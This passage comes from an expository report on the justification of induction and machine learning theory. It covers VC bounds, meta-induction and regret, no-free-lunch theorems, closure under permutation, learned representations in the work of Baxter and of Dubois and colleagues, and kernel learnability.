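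Learners also differ in what they require of a model. A Bayesian learner starts with a *prior*, a probability distribution over the hypotheses, and updates it as data come in. If the prior expresses what the user believes, the predictions are the best ones given those beliefs. But many users choose a prior partly for convenience and assume only that the model contains the true hypothesis. If it doesn't, a Bayesian learner can sometimes fail to converge on the best hypothesis in the model, however much data it receives. Empirical risk minimisation requires only that the model contain a useful hypothesis, even if none is true.

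### VC dimension

Many models contain infinitely many hypotheses, so counting them gives no bound. Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis instead measured how flexibly the hypotheses can label data. The *VC dimension* of a model is the size of the largest set of inputs that its hypotheses can label in every possible way.

Suppose each hypothesis calls a bowl tasty if its temperature is below some threshold, and nasty otherwise. A single bowl can get either label, but with two bowls at different temperatures, no threshold makes the hotter one tasty and the cooler one nasty. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although there are infinitely many thresholds. For straight lines that divide a map into two parts, the VC dimension is 3. Lines can divide three towns in all eight ways if the towns form a triangle. If four towns are at the corners of a square, no line separates one diagonal pair from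 the other, and for every other arrangement of four towns there is also at least one division that no line can make.

Let d be the VC dimension and n the number of independent examples. With probability at least 1 − δ, the hypothesis that empirical risk minimisation returns has an error rate of at most

(lowest error rate in the model) + c√((d + ln(1/δ))/n),

where c is a constant that is the same for all models and all distributions.

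The first term is there because the proof only compares the returned hypothesis with the best one in the model. With enough data, the training error of *every* hypothesis in the model is within some small amount g of its true error rate. The returned hypothesis therefore has a true error rate at most g above its training error. Its training error is no higher than that of the best hypothesis, which is at most g above the best hypothesis's true error rate. So the returned hypothesis's true error rate is at most 2g above that of the best one, but the proof doesn't limit how high the best one's error rate is.

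The example of the house and the well from the first section shows what this means for representations. Suppose the houses are spread evenly over a square four kilometres wide with the well at its centre, and a house has water exactly when it is within a kilometre of the well. A learner predicts water when the first number in a house's code is below some threshold. The VC dimension is 1 whether this number is the distance from the well or the distance east, so the second term in the guarantee is the same for both codes. The best threshold makes no errors with the first code, but with the second it predicts that no house has water, which is wrong for about 20% of houses however much data the learner has.

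A model has to exclude some labelings to be useful. If there are at most d/2 examples, the worst-case theorem applies again, because the model contains every labeling of a large enough set of inputs. Any learner then has an expected error rate of at least 1/4 in some environment where the model contains a perfect hypothesis.

Deep learning is a hard case for this view, as Sterkenburg and Grünwald acknowledge. Large neural networks can represent almost any continuous function, so we can learn very little about a network's bias from the set of functions it can compute. Much of the bias comes from the training procedure, which adjusts the network in small steps. Many settings fit the data perfectly, and training tends to find those that work almost as well after coarse rounding. This makes the learner hard to separate from the model, so it is unclear what the learner's performance should be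 judged relative to.

### Local facts

Some philosophers had already argued that induction needs no single assumption about the whole world. Hume thought it needed one, the uniformity of nature, but Elliott Sober objected that Hume had confused the claim that every inductive inference needs some assumption with the claim that they all need the same one. The first doesn't imply the second, just as the fact that everybody has a mother doesn't imply that everybody has the same mother.

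John Norton's *material theory of induction* goes further: it says that there are no universal rules of induction, and that facts about a domain justify inferences within it. If a few samples of bismuth melt at a certain temperature, a chemist can infer that all bismuth does, because samples of an element generally agree in such properties. The same inference about wax is much weaker, because "wax" covers many different mixtures. The two inferences have the same form, so their form can't explain why one is better.

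Norton rejects all formal schemes for induction, including the Bayesian one. Sterkenburg and Grünwald keep the general rules and put the local facts into the model. The two approaches reach the same conclusion about bismuth. A chemist who knows how elements behave can use a model in which every hypothesis gives all samples of bismuth the same melting point, and one careful measurement is then enough to choose between the hypotheses.

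The chemist learned how elements behave from earlier inductions, though, and these relied on other facts. Hume's circle has become a regress. Samir Okasha, another defender of the local approach, finds this less troubling than having all of induction rest on one enormous, untestable assumption. Sterkenburg and Grünwald don't think that settles the matter, and they doubt that Norton escapes the regress. The local approach does describe what scientists usually argue about. When someone questions the bismuth inference, the discussion is about whether the sample was pure, not about whether nature is uniform. (Marc Lange disagrees even here, citing episodes in which scientists drew conclusions with hardly any theory about the domain.)

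### Weighting methods by their records

Gerhard Schurz tries to justify induction without relying on facts about a domain or on random sampling. Reichenbach argued that induction is the best anyone can do, but Schurz (2023), in *In Search for Optimal Methods*, objects that a clairvoyant might do better, and nobody can rule that out in advance. Schurz therefore applies induction to methods instead of events. A *meta-inductivist* looks at the records of all the available methods, including any clairvoyants', and relies more on the successful ones.

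Copying the method with the best record so far doesn't always work. Suppose one method predicts tasty oatmeal every day, another predicts nasty oatmeal every day, and the copier follows the first when they are tied. If nasty and tasty days alternate, starting with a nasty one, the copier is wrong every day, while each method is right half the time.

In Schurz's preferred version, the meta-inductivist's forecast is a weighted average of all the methods' forecasts. Method i gets the weight e^(−ηLᵢ), where Lᵢ is its total loss so far and η controls how quickly the weights respond to losses. Each day's loss is between 0 and 1.

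A short proof shows that this never does much worse than the best method. Let W be the sum of the weights, which starts at N if there are N methods. After T days, W is at least the weight of the best method alone, e^(−ηL*), where L* is that method's total loss. But on any day when the meta-inductivist loses ℓ, W falls to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value. If L is the meta-inductivist's total loss, it follows that

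e^(−ηL*) ≤ N e^(−ηL + η²T/8), and so L − L* ≤ (ln N)/η + ηT/8.

The right-hand side is smallest when η = √(8 ln N / T). The average regret per day is then at most √(ln N / 2T), which is about 0.034 for ten methods and 1,000 days. The proof uses no assumption about the environment.

It does have other conditions. The daily step requires a *convex* loss, meaning that the loss of an averaged forecast is never more than the average of the separate losses. Absolute and squared distance are both convex. The meta-inductivist must see every method's forecast and record, and must know T in advance to set η. Schurz instead lets η shrink from day to day, and states a bound of 1.77√(ln N / n) after any number of days n. For ten methods and 1,000 days, the bound is about 0.085.

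A forecaster who must choose between "tasty" and "nasty" cannot predict a weighted average, and an environment that reacts to the choice can make every choice wrong. Choosing at random with the weights as probabilities restores the bound for expected success, but only if the oatmeal doesn't depend on the random choice. Schurz finds that condition unacceptable in an answer to Hume. He proposes a group of k forecasters who divide their predictions in proportion to the weights, so that with ten forecasters and a weighted average of 0.7, seven predict "tasty". The bound then holds for the group's average success with an extra regret of at most 1/(2k), though an individual member could still do very badly.

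Even where averaging is possible, the bound applies only to the total over the whole run. Suppose the same two methods face oatmeal that is tasty for 1,000 days and then nasty for 1,000 days. With η set for 2,000 days, the meta-inductivist gives more than 99% of the weight to "tasty" on each of the first 900 nasty days, while the method that predicts "nasty" is right every time. Yet by the end each method has been right 1,000 times, and the meta-inductivist's total is within one of that. The regret is tiny because it is measured only against someone who sticks to one method throughout.

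In the second part of his argument, Schurz says that once mathematics has justified meta-induction, the good record of ordinary inductive methods justifies continuing to prefer them, without circularity. He is right that this avoids the old circle of trusting induction because it has worked so far. The bound supports a policy of following good records, because that policy can't end up far behind any single method in the pool. But it doesn't imply that tomorrow's forecast is likely to be right. Schurz says his argument shows optimality and not reliability, since in a hostile world meta-induction may only be "the best of a bad lot".

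### Wolpert's answer

Schurz (2016) noted in *No Free Lunch Theorem, Inductive Skepticism, and the Optimality of Meta-Induction* that his result seems to conflict with the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert answers that there is no conflict. If all sequences count equally, a meta-inductivist has the same average success as anyone else. The regret bound instead concerns what he calls a head-to-head comparison. Against any method in the pool, the meta-inductivist can do much better in some environments and never does more than slightly worse. Wolpert adds that under standard Bayesian decision theory this pattern gives no reason to prefer a method, and he rejects the claim that the result solves Hume's problem.

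Schurz replies in *Meta-induction as a solution to the no free lunch theorem* (2023) that the averages are equal only under uniform weights. These weights assign probability zero to the set of infinite sequences on which meta-induction beats weaker methods in the long run, although that set is uncountable. He concedes that the meta-inductivist has a small regret over shorter periods, but thinks this is worth accepting for high success in regular environments and protection against heavy losses in irregular ones.

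Both are right about the mathematics, so the question is who has a reason to care about regret. Someone who gives every sequence equal weight has no reason to prefer any method of prediction, including meta-induction. Someone who has no weights to give cannot compute the averages that Wolpert relies on, but can still use the regret bound, because it holds in every environment. That seems to be a real but limited advantage. It won't satisfy someone who wants accurate predictions, because a method can do as well as the alternatives and still predict badly.

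Wolpert also accuses Schurz of favouring a prior that makes all *frequencies* equally likely, whereas the no-free-lunch average makes all *patterns* equally likely. Over three days of oatmeal, the prior over frequencies gives each possible number of tasty days, from zero to three, a probability of 1/4. After two tasty days, the third is therefore tasty with probability 3/4, compared with 1/2 under the prior over patterns. Wolpert notes that statistical physics uses the prior over patterns with great success. Schurz answers that he never endorsed the prior over frequencies and that his bound needs neither prior. Success in physics is a reason to give equal weight to the states of a magnet, but it is little reason to give equal weight to every pattern of tasty days.

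Wolpert also uses his cross-validation example against the claim that meta-induction succeeds whenever any method does. Schurz replies that the claim covers only accessible methods. If the reverse of cross-validation is one of them, the meta-inductivist will come to follow it wherever it keeps outperforming the others. Wolpert is more convincing about scientific practice. Scientists consider few theories at a time and change them rarely, so we learn little about how well science works from a guarantee for people who adjust their weights after every observation.

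### Who chooses the model

The main objection to all these proposals is that they justify how someone uses a model or a pool of methods, but not the choice of that model or pool. Ebtekar and colleagues raise this objection against learning theory, which favours small classes of hypotheses but gives no way to choose between equally small ones, such as their two families of 361 functions. A small class prevents *overfitting*, where a hypothesis does much better on the training data than on new cases, but it may *underfit*, which means that none of its hypotheses fits even the training data well. A class rich enough to fit anything, combined with a preference for some hypotheses over others, will fit the data, but the result will generalise only if the preference happens to suit the environment.

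Sterkenburg and Grünwald largely accept this. A complete justification of a learner's conclusions would have to cover both the model and how someone turned a practical question into a learning problem, including the choice of inputs and labels. So someone chooses a representation even before choosing a model, for example by deciding that oatmeal has eight kinds. They deny only that the theorems make Hume's problem of induction any worse. The reasons for choosing a model soon lead back to beliefs that didn't come from a learning algorithm, and justifying those beliefs already raises Hume's problem.

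*The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) argues that using a procedure to choose the model still leaves assumptions to justify, because any procedure for judging whether a way of framing a question is adequate is itself a way of framing it. This is correct if the aim is a procedure that needs no assumptions, but procedures for choosing a model can still be useful. Under random sampling, for example, cross-validation reliably finds a model nearly as good as the best of the candidates.

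Meta-induction can do the same for representations, without random sampling. Give one learner each of the 40,320 codes that keep all the information about the eight kinds of oatmeal, and treat each pairing of learner and code as a separate method. Over 1,000 bowls, the average regret relative to the best code is at most about 0.073, so nobody needs to know in advance which code is best. (With only eight kinds of bowl the learner could look up most of the answers by then anyway.)

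With 40 yes-or-no features, there are (2^40)! such codes. Even if someone could run them all, the bound would stay above 1, and so exclude nothing, for about the first 15 trillion rounds. A useful guarantee has to start with a far shorter list of codes, and the bound can't be used to decide which ones to leave out.

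## How narrowing the environments changes what a good representation is

Anyone who leaves a code off the list assumes that the environments it suits will not come up. Even if this assumption rules out most of the possible environments, the remaining codes can still perform exactly equally well. Whether some perform better than others depends on which environments are ruled out.

### Matching a method to the weights

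The weighted sum that gives a search method's expected performance is an *inner product* of two lists of numbers. In a simplified form, Wolpert's formula for it is

E(a) = Σ P(f) v(a, f),

where P(f) is the weight of environment f, v(a, f) is how well method a does there, and the sum runs over all environments. (His own version gives the probability of each level of performance, but it has the same structure.) The first list describes the world and contains nothing about the method, while the second describes the method and contains nothing about the world. Wolpert calls a method "aligned" with the weights if its high entries fall where the weights are large.

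By the no-free-lunch theorem, the entries v(a, f) add up to the same total for every method that never repeats a point. If there are N environments and v̄ is the average that all these methods share, then

E(a) = v̄ + Σ (P(f) − 1/N) v(a, f).

So one method can do better than another only because the actual weights are unequal. The same is true of codes. If we keep the method and swap one code for another, each with exactly one codeword per object, the total again stays the same.

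Wolpert observes that people who design search methods usually choose their weights implicitly, by focusing on some class of problems. He presumes that the thousands of person-years spent on the travelling salesman problem have produced methods aligned with the maps researchers care about.

Radcliffe and Surry's definition of a good representation compares a method's average over a class with its average over all problems, so it doesn't compare representations with each other. In the three-cupboard example, suppose that exactly two cupboards contain a clean bowl. Opening them in order then takes 4/3 tries on average, however the household numbers them, compared with 1.5 over all eight arrangements. By the definition, every numbering is good for this class because the class is easy, but no numbering is better than another.

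One code can be better than another only if the problems have some structure that it reveals and the other hides. Radcliffe and Surry describe an ideal case where a solution's score is the sum of separate scores, one for each component of its code. With ten components and ten settings for each, there are ten billion combinations, but a search that adjusts one component at a time finds the best after 91 tries.

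An objective can split into independent parts in one code but not in another. Someone who wants a certain temperature and flow in a shower would like one control for each. With a hot tap and a cold tap, turning either one changes both temperature and flow, so the bather has to go back and forth between the taps. But a plumber who has to set the hot supply to six litres a minute and the cold supply to four is better off with the two taps.

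Radcliffe and Surry work on evolutionary algorithms, which keep a population of candidate solutions and combine them. They note the irony that these algorithms would probably not compare well in the ideal case, where a simple hill climber is already as good as possible. They expect evolutionary algorithms to do best with a code somewhere between fully separable and random. So even for a fixed class of problems, the best code for one method may not be the best for another.

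### Four codes for a round trip

A travelling salesman with n cities to visit has (n − 1)!/2 different round trips to choose from, which is three for four cities and about 4.7 × 10^155 for 100. The 4,950 distances between pairs of cities determine the lengths of all the trips through 100 cities, so these problems are a very narrow class among all the ways of assigning lengths to trips. If someone randomly reshuffled the lengths among the trips, almost certainly no set of distances would produce the result.

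*Fitness Variance of Formae and Performance Prediction* (Radcliffe and Surry, 1994) describes in detail the comparison of four codes mentioned in the first section. The *permutation* code lists the cities in the order visited, so one component might be that city 57 comes 23rd. The *undirected edge* code lists the stretches between consecutive cities, so the trip 1-2-3-4 becomes 12, 23, 34 and 41. The *directed edge* code also records the direction of travel, and the *corner* code uses the corners of the trip.

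A fair comparison has to use the same search with every code. This is difficult because evolutionary algorithms often cut two solutions into sections and splice them together, and doing this with two lists of cities usually produces a list that repeats some cities and misses others. Radcliffe and Surry therefore defined their operations to work with any components, so that only the components differ from code to code. One operation builds a new trip from alternate sections of its two parents, leaving out components that conflict with those already in place. It then fills the gaps from the unused sections, and fills any that remain at random.

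The corner code had the smallest spread, meaning that trip length varied least once some of a trip's components were fixed. This is probably because trip length is a sum over stretches, so a component matters to the extent that it determines which cities are neighbours. Holding half the positions in the permutation code constant fixes both ends of only about a quarter of the stretches. Holding half the edges constant fixes half the stretches, and holding half the corners constant fixes about three quarters if a corner consists of a city and its two neighbours.

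This also shows a weakness in spread as a measure of quality. If a code had a single component that contained the whole trip, fixing that component would leave no spread, but a search could only try one trip after another. Radcliffe and Surry expected a small spread to help only "other things being equal", and here the codes' components differ in size. Their experiments still support the measure for these four codes.

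### When relabeling changes the class

With only four inputs, we can see exactly when a class gives one code an advantage. Let a, b, c and d be the jeweller's early green, late green, early blue and late blue stones. Each of the 16 labelings is a possible set of kinds that sell well. One code sorts the stones by colour, another by date, and the third into grue and bleen. Each again uses the best answers it allows. The table gives the average number of errors.

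| Environment class | Green or blue | Early or late | Grue or bleen |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 labelings | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The six in which exactly two kinds sell well | 4/3 | 4/3 | 4/3 |
| The four in which the date makes no difference | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| The four in which the colour makes no difference | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The six in at least one of the last two classes | 2/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

A jeweller who knows that exactly two kinds sell well can rule out ten of the 16 labelings, but the three codes still tie. Each code makes no errors in two of the remaining six labelings and two errors in each of the other four.

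Knowing that the date makes no difference excludes only two more labelings, but the colour code then makes no errors. The colour code also lets the jeweller learn faster. After selling only the early stones, a and c, the jeweller can predict how the late ones will sell. With "grue" and "bleen", the same sales lead to two wrong predictions whenever one colour sells well and the other does not. If colour makes no difference instead, "early" and "late" become the code that makes no errors. So "green" is a better word than "grue" over a class of environments in which the date does not matter, and someone needs a reason to believe that the market belongs to that class.

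The last row shows what happens when a class keeps part of its symmetry. Swapping b and c turns every labeling in this class into another one in the class, and it also turns the colour code into the date code, so those two codes tie. Both beat the third. Many real classes have some symmetry like this. If we rename the cities on every possible map, we get the same collection of maps, so two codes for round trips that differ only in city names must tie.

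We can also give the labelings different weights. Let p be the total weight of the two labelings in which one colour sells well and the other badly, and q the total weight of the two in which one date sells well and the other badly. The expected number of errors with the colour code, minus the expected number with the date code, is 2(q − p). The other 12 labelings don't affect this difference. The weights can therefore be far from equal and still give no reason to prefer either code. For example, 99% of the weight could be on the labeling in which everything sells well, as long as p = q.

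A class is *closed under permutation* if it contains the same functions however we relabel the inputs. The class with exactly two good sellers is closed, because relabeling the stones never changes how many kinds sell well. The class in which the date makes no difference is not closed, because exchanging b and c turns "green stones sell well" into "early stones sell well", which is outside the class.

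Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that all search methods that never repeat a point have the same average performance over a class of functions if and only if the class is closed under permutation. The average gives every function in the class equal weight, and the result holds for every performance measure that depends only on the function values the method finds. Igel and Toussaint state the theorem in this form in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*.

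*Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) uses a test the same size as the jeweller's problem, with 16 functions and the 24 orders in which a search can visit four points. Suppose the jeweller tries one kind of stone after another until one sells well. If exactly two kinds sell well, each of the 24 orders takes an average of 5/3 tries. If the date makes no difference and at least one kind sells well, the 16 orders that switch colour after the first try take an average of 4/3 tries, and the other eight still take 5/3.

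A class that is not closed cannot produce a complete tie. It contains some function f but not g, where g is f with its inputs relabeled. Suppose one method visits the inputs in a fixed order and a second visits them in the relabeled order. When the second method searches f, it finds a certain list of values. The first method could find that list only by searching g, which is not in the class. A measure that scores this list one and every other list zero therefore gives the two methods different averages.

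That measure is artificial, and the theorem does not imply that the methods differ by a measure anyone cares about. Closure guarantees a tie, but methods can also make equal numbers of errors in a class that is not closed. For example, the class whose only member is "early green stones sell well and nothing else does" is not closed, and each of the three codes makes one error in it.

Igel and Toussaint counted how many classes are closed. Relabeling the inputs never changes how many of them have each value, so all functions with the same counts form a block, and a closed class contains all of a block or none of it. With four inputs and two labels, there are five blocks, one for each number of yeses from zero to four, so 2⁵ − 1 = 31 of the 65,535 nonempty classes are closed. For the eight kinds of oatmeal, there are nine blocks, so 511 of about 10^77 classes are closed.

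One paper concludes that someone who says "I'm only interested in a subset of all possible functions, so the theorems do not apply" is almost certainly right, if every subset is equally likely to be chosen. But nobody picks a class of problems that way. Someone who objects to treating all environments as equally likely can hardly rely on this argument, because it treats all classes of environments as equally likely.

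Their other argument is better, because it starts from something people know about their problems. Temperatures in neighbouring villages along a road might never differ by more than three degrees, even though on some days the warmest village is ten degrees warmer than the coldest. If we relabel the villages so that these two become neighbours, the readings break the three-degree rule, so the class of possible readings is not closed under relabelling. The same holds for any class in which the steepest change between neighbours is always smaller than the largest difference found anywhere in the class. A similar argument applies when there is a limit on how many separate low points a function can have.

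A limit of that kind breaks the tie between binary and Gray code. Each code has a trap in eight of the 24 cost orders for the numbers 0 to 3. Eight of the 24 orders have a single low point, and among these, binary has a trap in four and Gray code in none. Gray code is therefore the better choice for this search if a single low point is expected. Its eight traps are all in other orders, so they don't matter if those orders never come up.

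Igel and Toussaint, in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extended the exact condition to unequal weights. The weights may differ from block to block, but functions in the same block must have the same weight. *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) calls such weights block-uniform. The jeweller could put 99% of the weight on the labeling in which everything sells well without breaking the tie, because that labeling is a block by itself.

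### Learning a code from other tasks

So far, someone who knew the class has chosen a code to suit it. In his thesis *Learning Internal Representations* (1994), Jonathan Baxter asked how a learner could find a suitable code from experience with other members of the class. He used the word "environment" for a probability distribution over learning problems. In this report's terms, that is an environment class with weights, and each problem drawn from it is a task.

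Baxter splits the learner into a code, which all tasks share, and a rule that turns codes into predictions and can differ from task to task. In handwriting recognition, the code might describe the strokes in an image, and each task would use its own rule to recognise one character from those strokes. Baxter measures the quality of a code by its average error over tasks when each task uses the best rule available for that code.

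In a 1995 conference paper with the same title, Baxter (1995) proves a bound on the number of examples needed to learn n tasks together. Up to constant factors, each task needs

m = a + b/n

examples, where a depends on how many rules the learner can choose from, and b on how many codes. If both parts are neural networks, a and b are roughly proportional to the numbers of adjustable parameters in them. Baxter expects b to be much larger than a in areas like speech and character recognition. That people can recognise a face after seeing it once suggests that, with the right code, very little remains to be learned.

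If a is 100 and b is 10,000, a single task needs 10,100 examples, ignoring the constants. If the learner learns 100 tasks together, each needs only 200, because the 10,000 examples needed to find the code are divided among them.

Doing well on *new* tasks from the same distribution is harder, since a code can suit the tasks used to find it and no others. Baxter's bound for this requires about b tasks as well as the examples for each. With the same numbers, that is 10,000 tasks with 101 examples each, or about a million examples in total. Afterwards a new task needs 100 examples instead of 10,100, so for someone who cares only about new tasks, the savings make up for the initial million examples after about a hundred tasks. The bound covers the worst possible distribution of tasks, and Baxter expects the requirements to be lower in practice.

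Baxter assumes that old and new tasks are independent draws from one distribution, which the traveller at the ten inns had no grounds to assume. Even then, the bound implies only that a code's measured quality on enough old tasks will be close to its true quality on new ones, not that a good code exists. If the distribution made all labelings equally likely, the learner could at least find out that every code did badly on the old tasks.

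Baxter tested the idea on a ring of ten pixels. Each input was a row of one to four adjacent lit pixels that could start anywhere on the ring, so there were 40 inputs. The tasks were yes-or-no questions whose answers depended only on how many pixels were lit. There are 2⁴ = 16 such questions, and Baxter left out the two whose answer is the same for every input.

As the theory predicts, the networks needed fewer examples per task when they learned more tasks together. More surprisingly, a code learned from a single task was already quite good for the others. A good code must ignore where the lit pixels are and keep the four patterns distinct. To learn even one task perfectly, a network must come close to ignoring position. In one run with a single task, the code barely distinguished one lit pixel from two, but a later network could magnify the tiny difference. With more tasks, the code separated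 all four patterns clearly.

Baxter found that a learner given a code known to be perfect for these tasks learned far faster than one that started from the raw pixels. The tests of the learned codes are weaker evidence about new tasks, because there are only 14 tasks. The largest training sets contained 21 draws, which cover about 11 of the 14 tasks on average, so most of the test tasks had already appeared in training.

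### Tasks that ignore some differences

Baxter's learner had to discover that position does not matter. In many applications people already know that certain changes do not matter, and they can use this knowledge to build a code without any labeled tasks. For example, a photograph of a cat still shows a cat after someone crops it slightly or changes its colours. In one kind of *self-supervised learning*, a network receives unlabeled images and altered copies of them, and learns to give each image and its copies similar codes.

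In *Improving Self-Supervised Learning by Characterizing Idealized Representations*, Dubois, Hashimoto and colleagues (2022) worked out what makes a code ideal. The permitted alterations divide the inputs into groups, and the environment class contains every task that gives all members of a group the same label. The learner is a *linear probe*, which separates codes only with a straight line or, in more dimensions, a flat surface. A code is ideal if each task in the class has a probe that solves it and if, for every number of examples, the code minimizes the worst-case error over all tasks and all probes that fit the examples equally well.

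They prove that a code is ideal exactly when it meets three conditions. All members of a group must have the same code, because otherwise a probe could fit one photograph of a cat and still be wrong about its cropped copy. A linear probe must also be able to tell from the code which group an input belongs to. Finally, if there are k groups, the code must use at least k − 1 dimensions.

The last condition comes from the same geometry as the four towns in the previous section. If a code places cats, dogs, oranges and lemons at the corners of a square, no straight line can separate one diagonal pair from the other. With a third dimension, the four groups can sit at the corners of a triangular pyramid, and a flat surface can split them into any two sets.

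This condition depends on the probe as much as on the tasks. A sufficiently flexible learner needs only one dimension, since it can cut a line into any number of pieces. Dubois and colleagues found the same pattern in an experiment with small photographs. Increasing the number of dimensions from 512 to 2,048 improved the accuracy of linear probes by about two percentage points but made less difference to probes that were small neural networks.

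They also calculate how many examples an ideal code requires. If the k groups are equally common, the worst-case expected error after n examples is

(1 − 1/k)ⁿ,

which is the probability that a new input comes from a group with no example so far. In the worst case the probe is wrong about all such groups. With 100 groups, it takes 459 examples to bring this below 1%, and with ten groups it takes 44. Dubois and colleagues therefore recommend alterations that are as drastic as possible, so that they merge the inputs into few groups, provided that they do not change any labels.

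Baxter's ring of pixels fits this formula. A code that ignores position sorts the 40 inputs into four groups, so the worst-case error after ten examples is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. Without such a code, each input is its own group, and the error is (39/40)¹⁰, or about 78%.

Whether an alteration changes a label depends on the task. Reflecting a photograph from left to right does not turn a cat into a dog, so a code for recognising animals can ignore the difference. But the same reflection turns a *b* into a *d*. A code that is ideal for the animals merges these letters, so no probe that uses it can tell them apart. Similarly, ignoring changes in colour helps a code tell cats from dogs but makes it worse at telling lemons from limes. A programmer who chooses which alterations the code should ignore is choosing an environment class, usually without writing it down. Wolpert says much the same of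 people who design search methods.

The no-free-lunch theorem still applies, but to groups instead of inputs. The class contains every way of labeling the groups, so it is closed under any relabeling of them, and examples from some groups give no information about the labels of the rest. That is why the formula counts only the groups with no example. Under certain assumptions, one of the training goals that Dubois and colleagues derive leads to a code in which any two groups are equally far apart. In this code a dog is no more similar to a wolf than to a lemon, as in Watanabe's ugly duckling theorem.

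Hardly anyone needs a classifier that separates dogs and lemons from wolves and oranges. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that only some of the tasks in their class are meaningful, and that the best code for those would be different. If most real tasks give dogs and wolves the same label, a code that places them close together would let a learner generalize from one to the other. But they say that defining the meaningful tasks would probably require considering the biases of the networks that produce the codes.

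Their theory still helped in practice. On ImageNet, linear probes were right 68.9% of the time with a code from their new method and 64.6% with one from SwAV, an established method. Part of this gain may come from increasing the number of dimensions from 2,048 to 8,192. In a separate comparison with longer training, their code also did better than SwAV's on most of the other image collections tested, which included photographs of food and cars, although the theory does not cover such transfers.

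### A single known environment

The opposite extreme from the class of all environments is a class with one member. If the jeweller knows that green stones sell well and blue ones do not, there is nothing left to learn, and a list of the four kinds with their verdicts is perfect. All the weight in Wolpert's formula is then on one environment f, so a method's expected performance is v(a, f), its performance in f. The quality of a code depends only on its fit, meaning how many verdicts someone who knows the code and the environment can get right.

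This measure hardly distinguishes between codes. There are 15 ways to sort four kinds of stone into groups, and four of them never put a good seller with a bad one. These four codes merge the two green kinds, the two blue kinds, both pairs or neither, and all of them fit perfectly. They also make no errors over the class in which the date makes no difference, but there a jeweller has to learn two verdicts if she merges both pairs, three if she merges one and four if she merges neither. In the known environment she has no verdicts to learn with any of the four codes, so grouping no longer has an advantage.

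In Baxter's realistic example, such a code has only two outputs: "yes" for any image of a handwritten 1, whatever its position or style, and "no" for every other image. With this code, a learner needs just one positive and one negative example to recognise the digit perfectly. Baxter thought this did not capture what people mean by a representation, because the code could not be used for any other task. For example, it gives a 7 and an 8 the same output, so a learner that has only the code cannot tell them apart.

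## What a fixed representation still cannot do in a narrower class

Baxter's code for the handwritten 1 is one bit long, and a code's length limits how many tasks it can serve. A one-bit code sorts the eight kinds of oatmeal into two groups, so someone who sees only the code can get every verdict right in 2² = 4 of the 256 environments. A two-bit code makes four groups, which raises the number to 2⁴ = 16, and a three-bit code makes eight, which covers all 2⁸ = 256. Each extra bit squares the number of tasks the code can serve without error.

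A longer code removes this limit. But even a code that loses no information can restrict a learner that reads it in a fixed way, sometimes even when the user knows the environment class exactly.

### A fixed total of learnability

*Kernel regression* predicts a number for a new input by taking a weighted combination of the numbers already observed. A fixed kernel determines the weights, so the learner uses the same representation for every task. Simon, Dickens and colleagues (2021) proved in *The Eigenlearning Framework* that, for any kernel, success is limited to a fixed total divided among tasks.

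Suppose the jeweller writes 1 for a kind of stone that sells well and −1 for one that sells badly. The *learnability* of a target is the true value times the predicted value, averaged over all kinds of stone. Perfect predictions give 1, and predictions unrelated to the truth give 0. Two targets are *orthogonal* if their product averages zero. With four kinds of stone, any four orthogonal targets form a complete set, which means every other target is a weighted sum of them. The law is that the learnabilities of a complete set add up to the number of examples if the regression fits the examples exactly. If it smooths them instead, the total is smaller.

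The jeweller has now sold one early green stone and one early blue one. If the green one sold well and the blue one badly, the sales fit both "green sells well, blue badly" and "grue sells well, bleen badly". With a kernel that gives colour nine times the weight of grue, the prediction is 0.9 times the first pattern plus 0.1 times the second. If both stones sold well, the regression divides its prediction between "everything sells well" and "early sells well, late badly". The table gives the learnabilities for three kernels.

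| Target | Favours colour | Equal weights | Favours grue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything sells well | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Green well, blue badly | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Early well, late badly | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Grue well, bleen badly | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Total | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The total is 2 for any kernel because kernel regression is linear, meaning that if we add two sets of results, the predictions add up too. For a linear rule, the sum of the learnabilities is the same for every complete orthogonal set (it is the trace of a matrix), so we can use the set that is easiest to calculate, which is the four targets that are each 2 for one kind of stone and 0 for the rest. If the jeweller has sold that kind, the regression reproduces the 2, and the learnability is (2 × 2)/4 = 1. If she hasn't, all her results are 0, so the regression predicts 0 everywhere and the learnability is 0. The total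 is therefore the number of kinds she has sold.

No such law holds for squared error. With equal weights, the mean squared error is 0.5 for each of the four targets. With the kernel that gives colour more weight, it is 0.02 for two targets and 1.62 for the other two, or 0.82 on average. So hedging with equal weights still gives a lower expected error if all four targets are equally likely.

Simon and colleagues call their theorem a stronger version of Wolpert's because it averages over only a complete set of targets, here four, instead of all 16 possible targets. The set must still be complete. If only the first two targets in the table ever occur, a kernel with all its weight on them learns both perfectly from the same two examples.

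The total grows by one with each example and stays the same however many features the kernel has, even infinitely many. Simon and colleagues also trained wide neural networks on ten points around a circle, and the total was again close to the number of examples, as theory predicts for very wide networks.

A learner that adapts its features to the results can exceed a fixed kernel's total learnability. For each subset of the features hot, bright and reeking, there is an environment where a bowl is tasty exactly when it has an even number of the features in that subset. These eight environments form a complete orthogonal set, so with three examples every kernel has a total learnability of 3 across them, an average of 3/8 per environment. But a learner that knows the eight environments can taste three bowls, each with a different one of the features and no others. Each result shows whether that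 bowl's feature is in the subset, so the learner learns all eight environments perfectly, for a total of 8. By the no-free-lunch theorem, it must do worse than average across the other 248 environments.

The gap becomes enormous with more features. One example is *parity*, which is whether an odd number of the features are present. Earlier work showed that, for the kernels that correspond to fully connected networks, parity over all d features is the least learnable of the 2^(d−1) parities over an odd number of features when d is odd. The learnabilities of these parities add up to at most n, the number of examples, so parity over all the features has a learnability of at most n/2^(d−1). The mean squared error is at least (1 − learnability)². With 41 features, such a kernel therefore needs about 550 billion examples to get the error below 1/4. A learner that knows the answer is some parity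 needs only 41 well-chosen examples, provided they are all labeled correctly.

### Fixed and adjustable features

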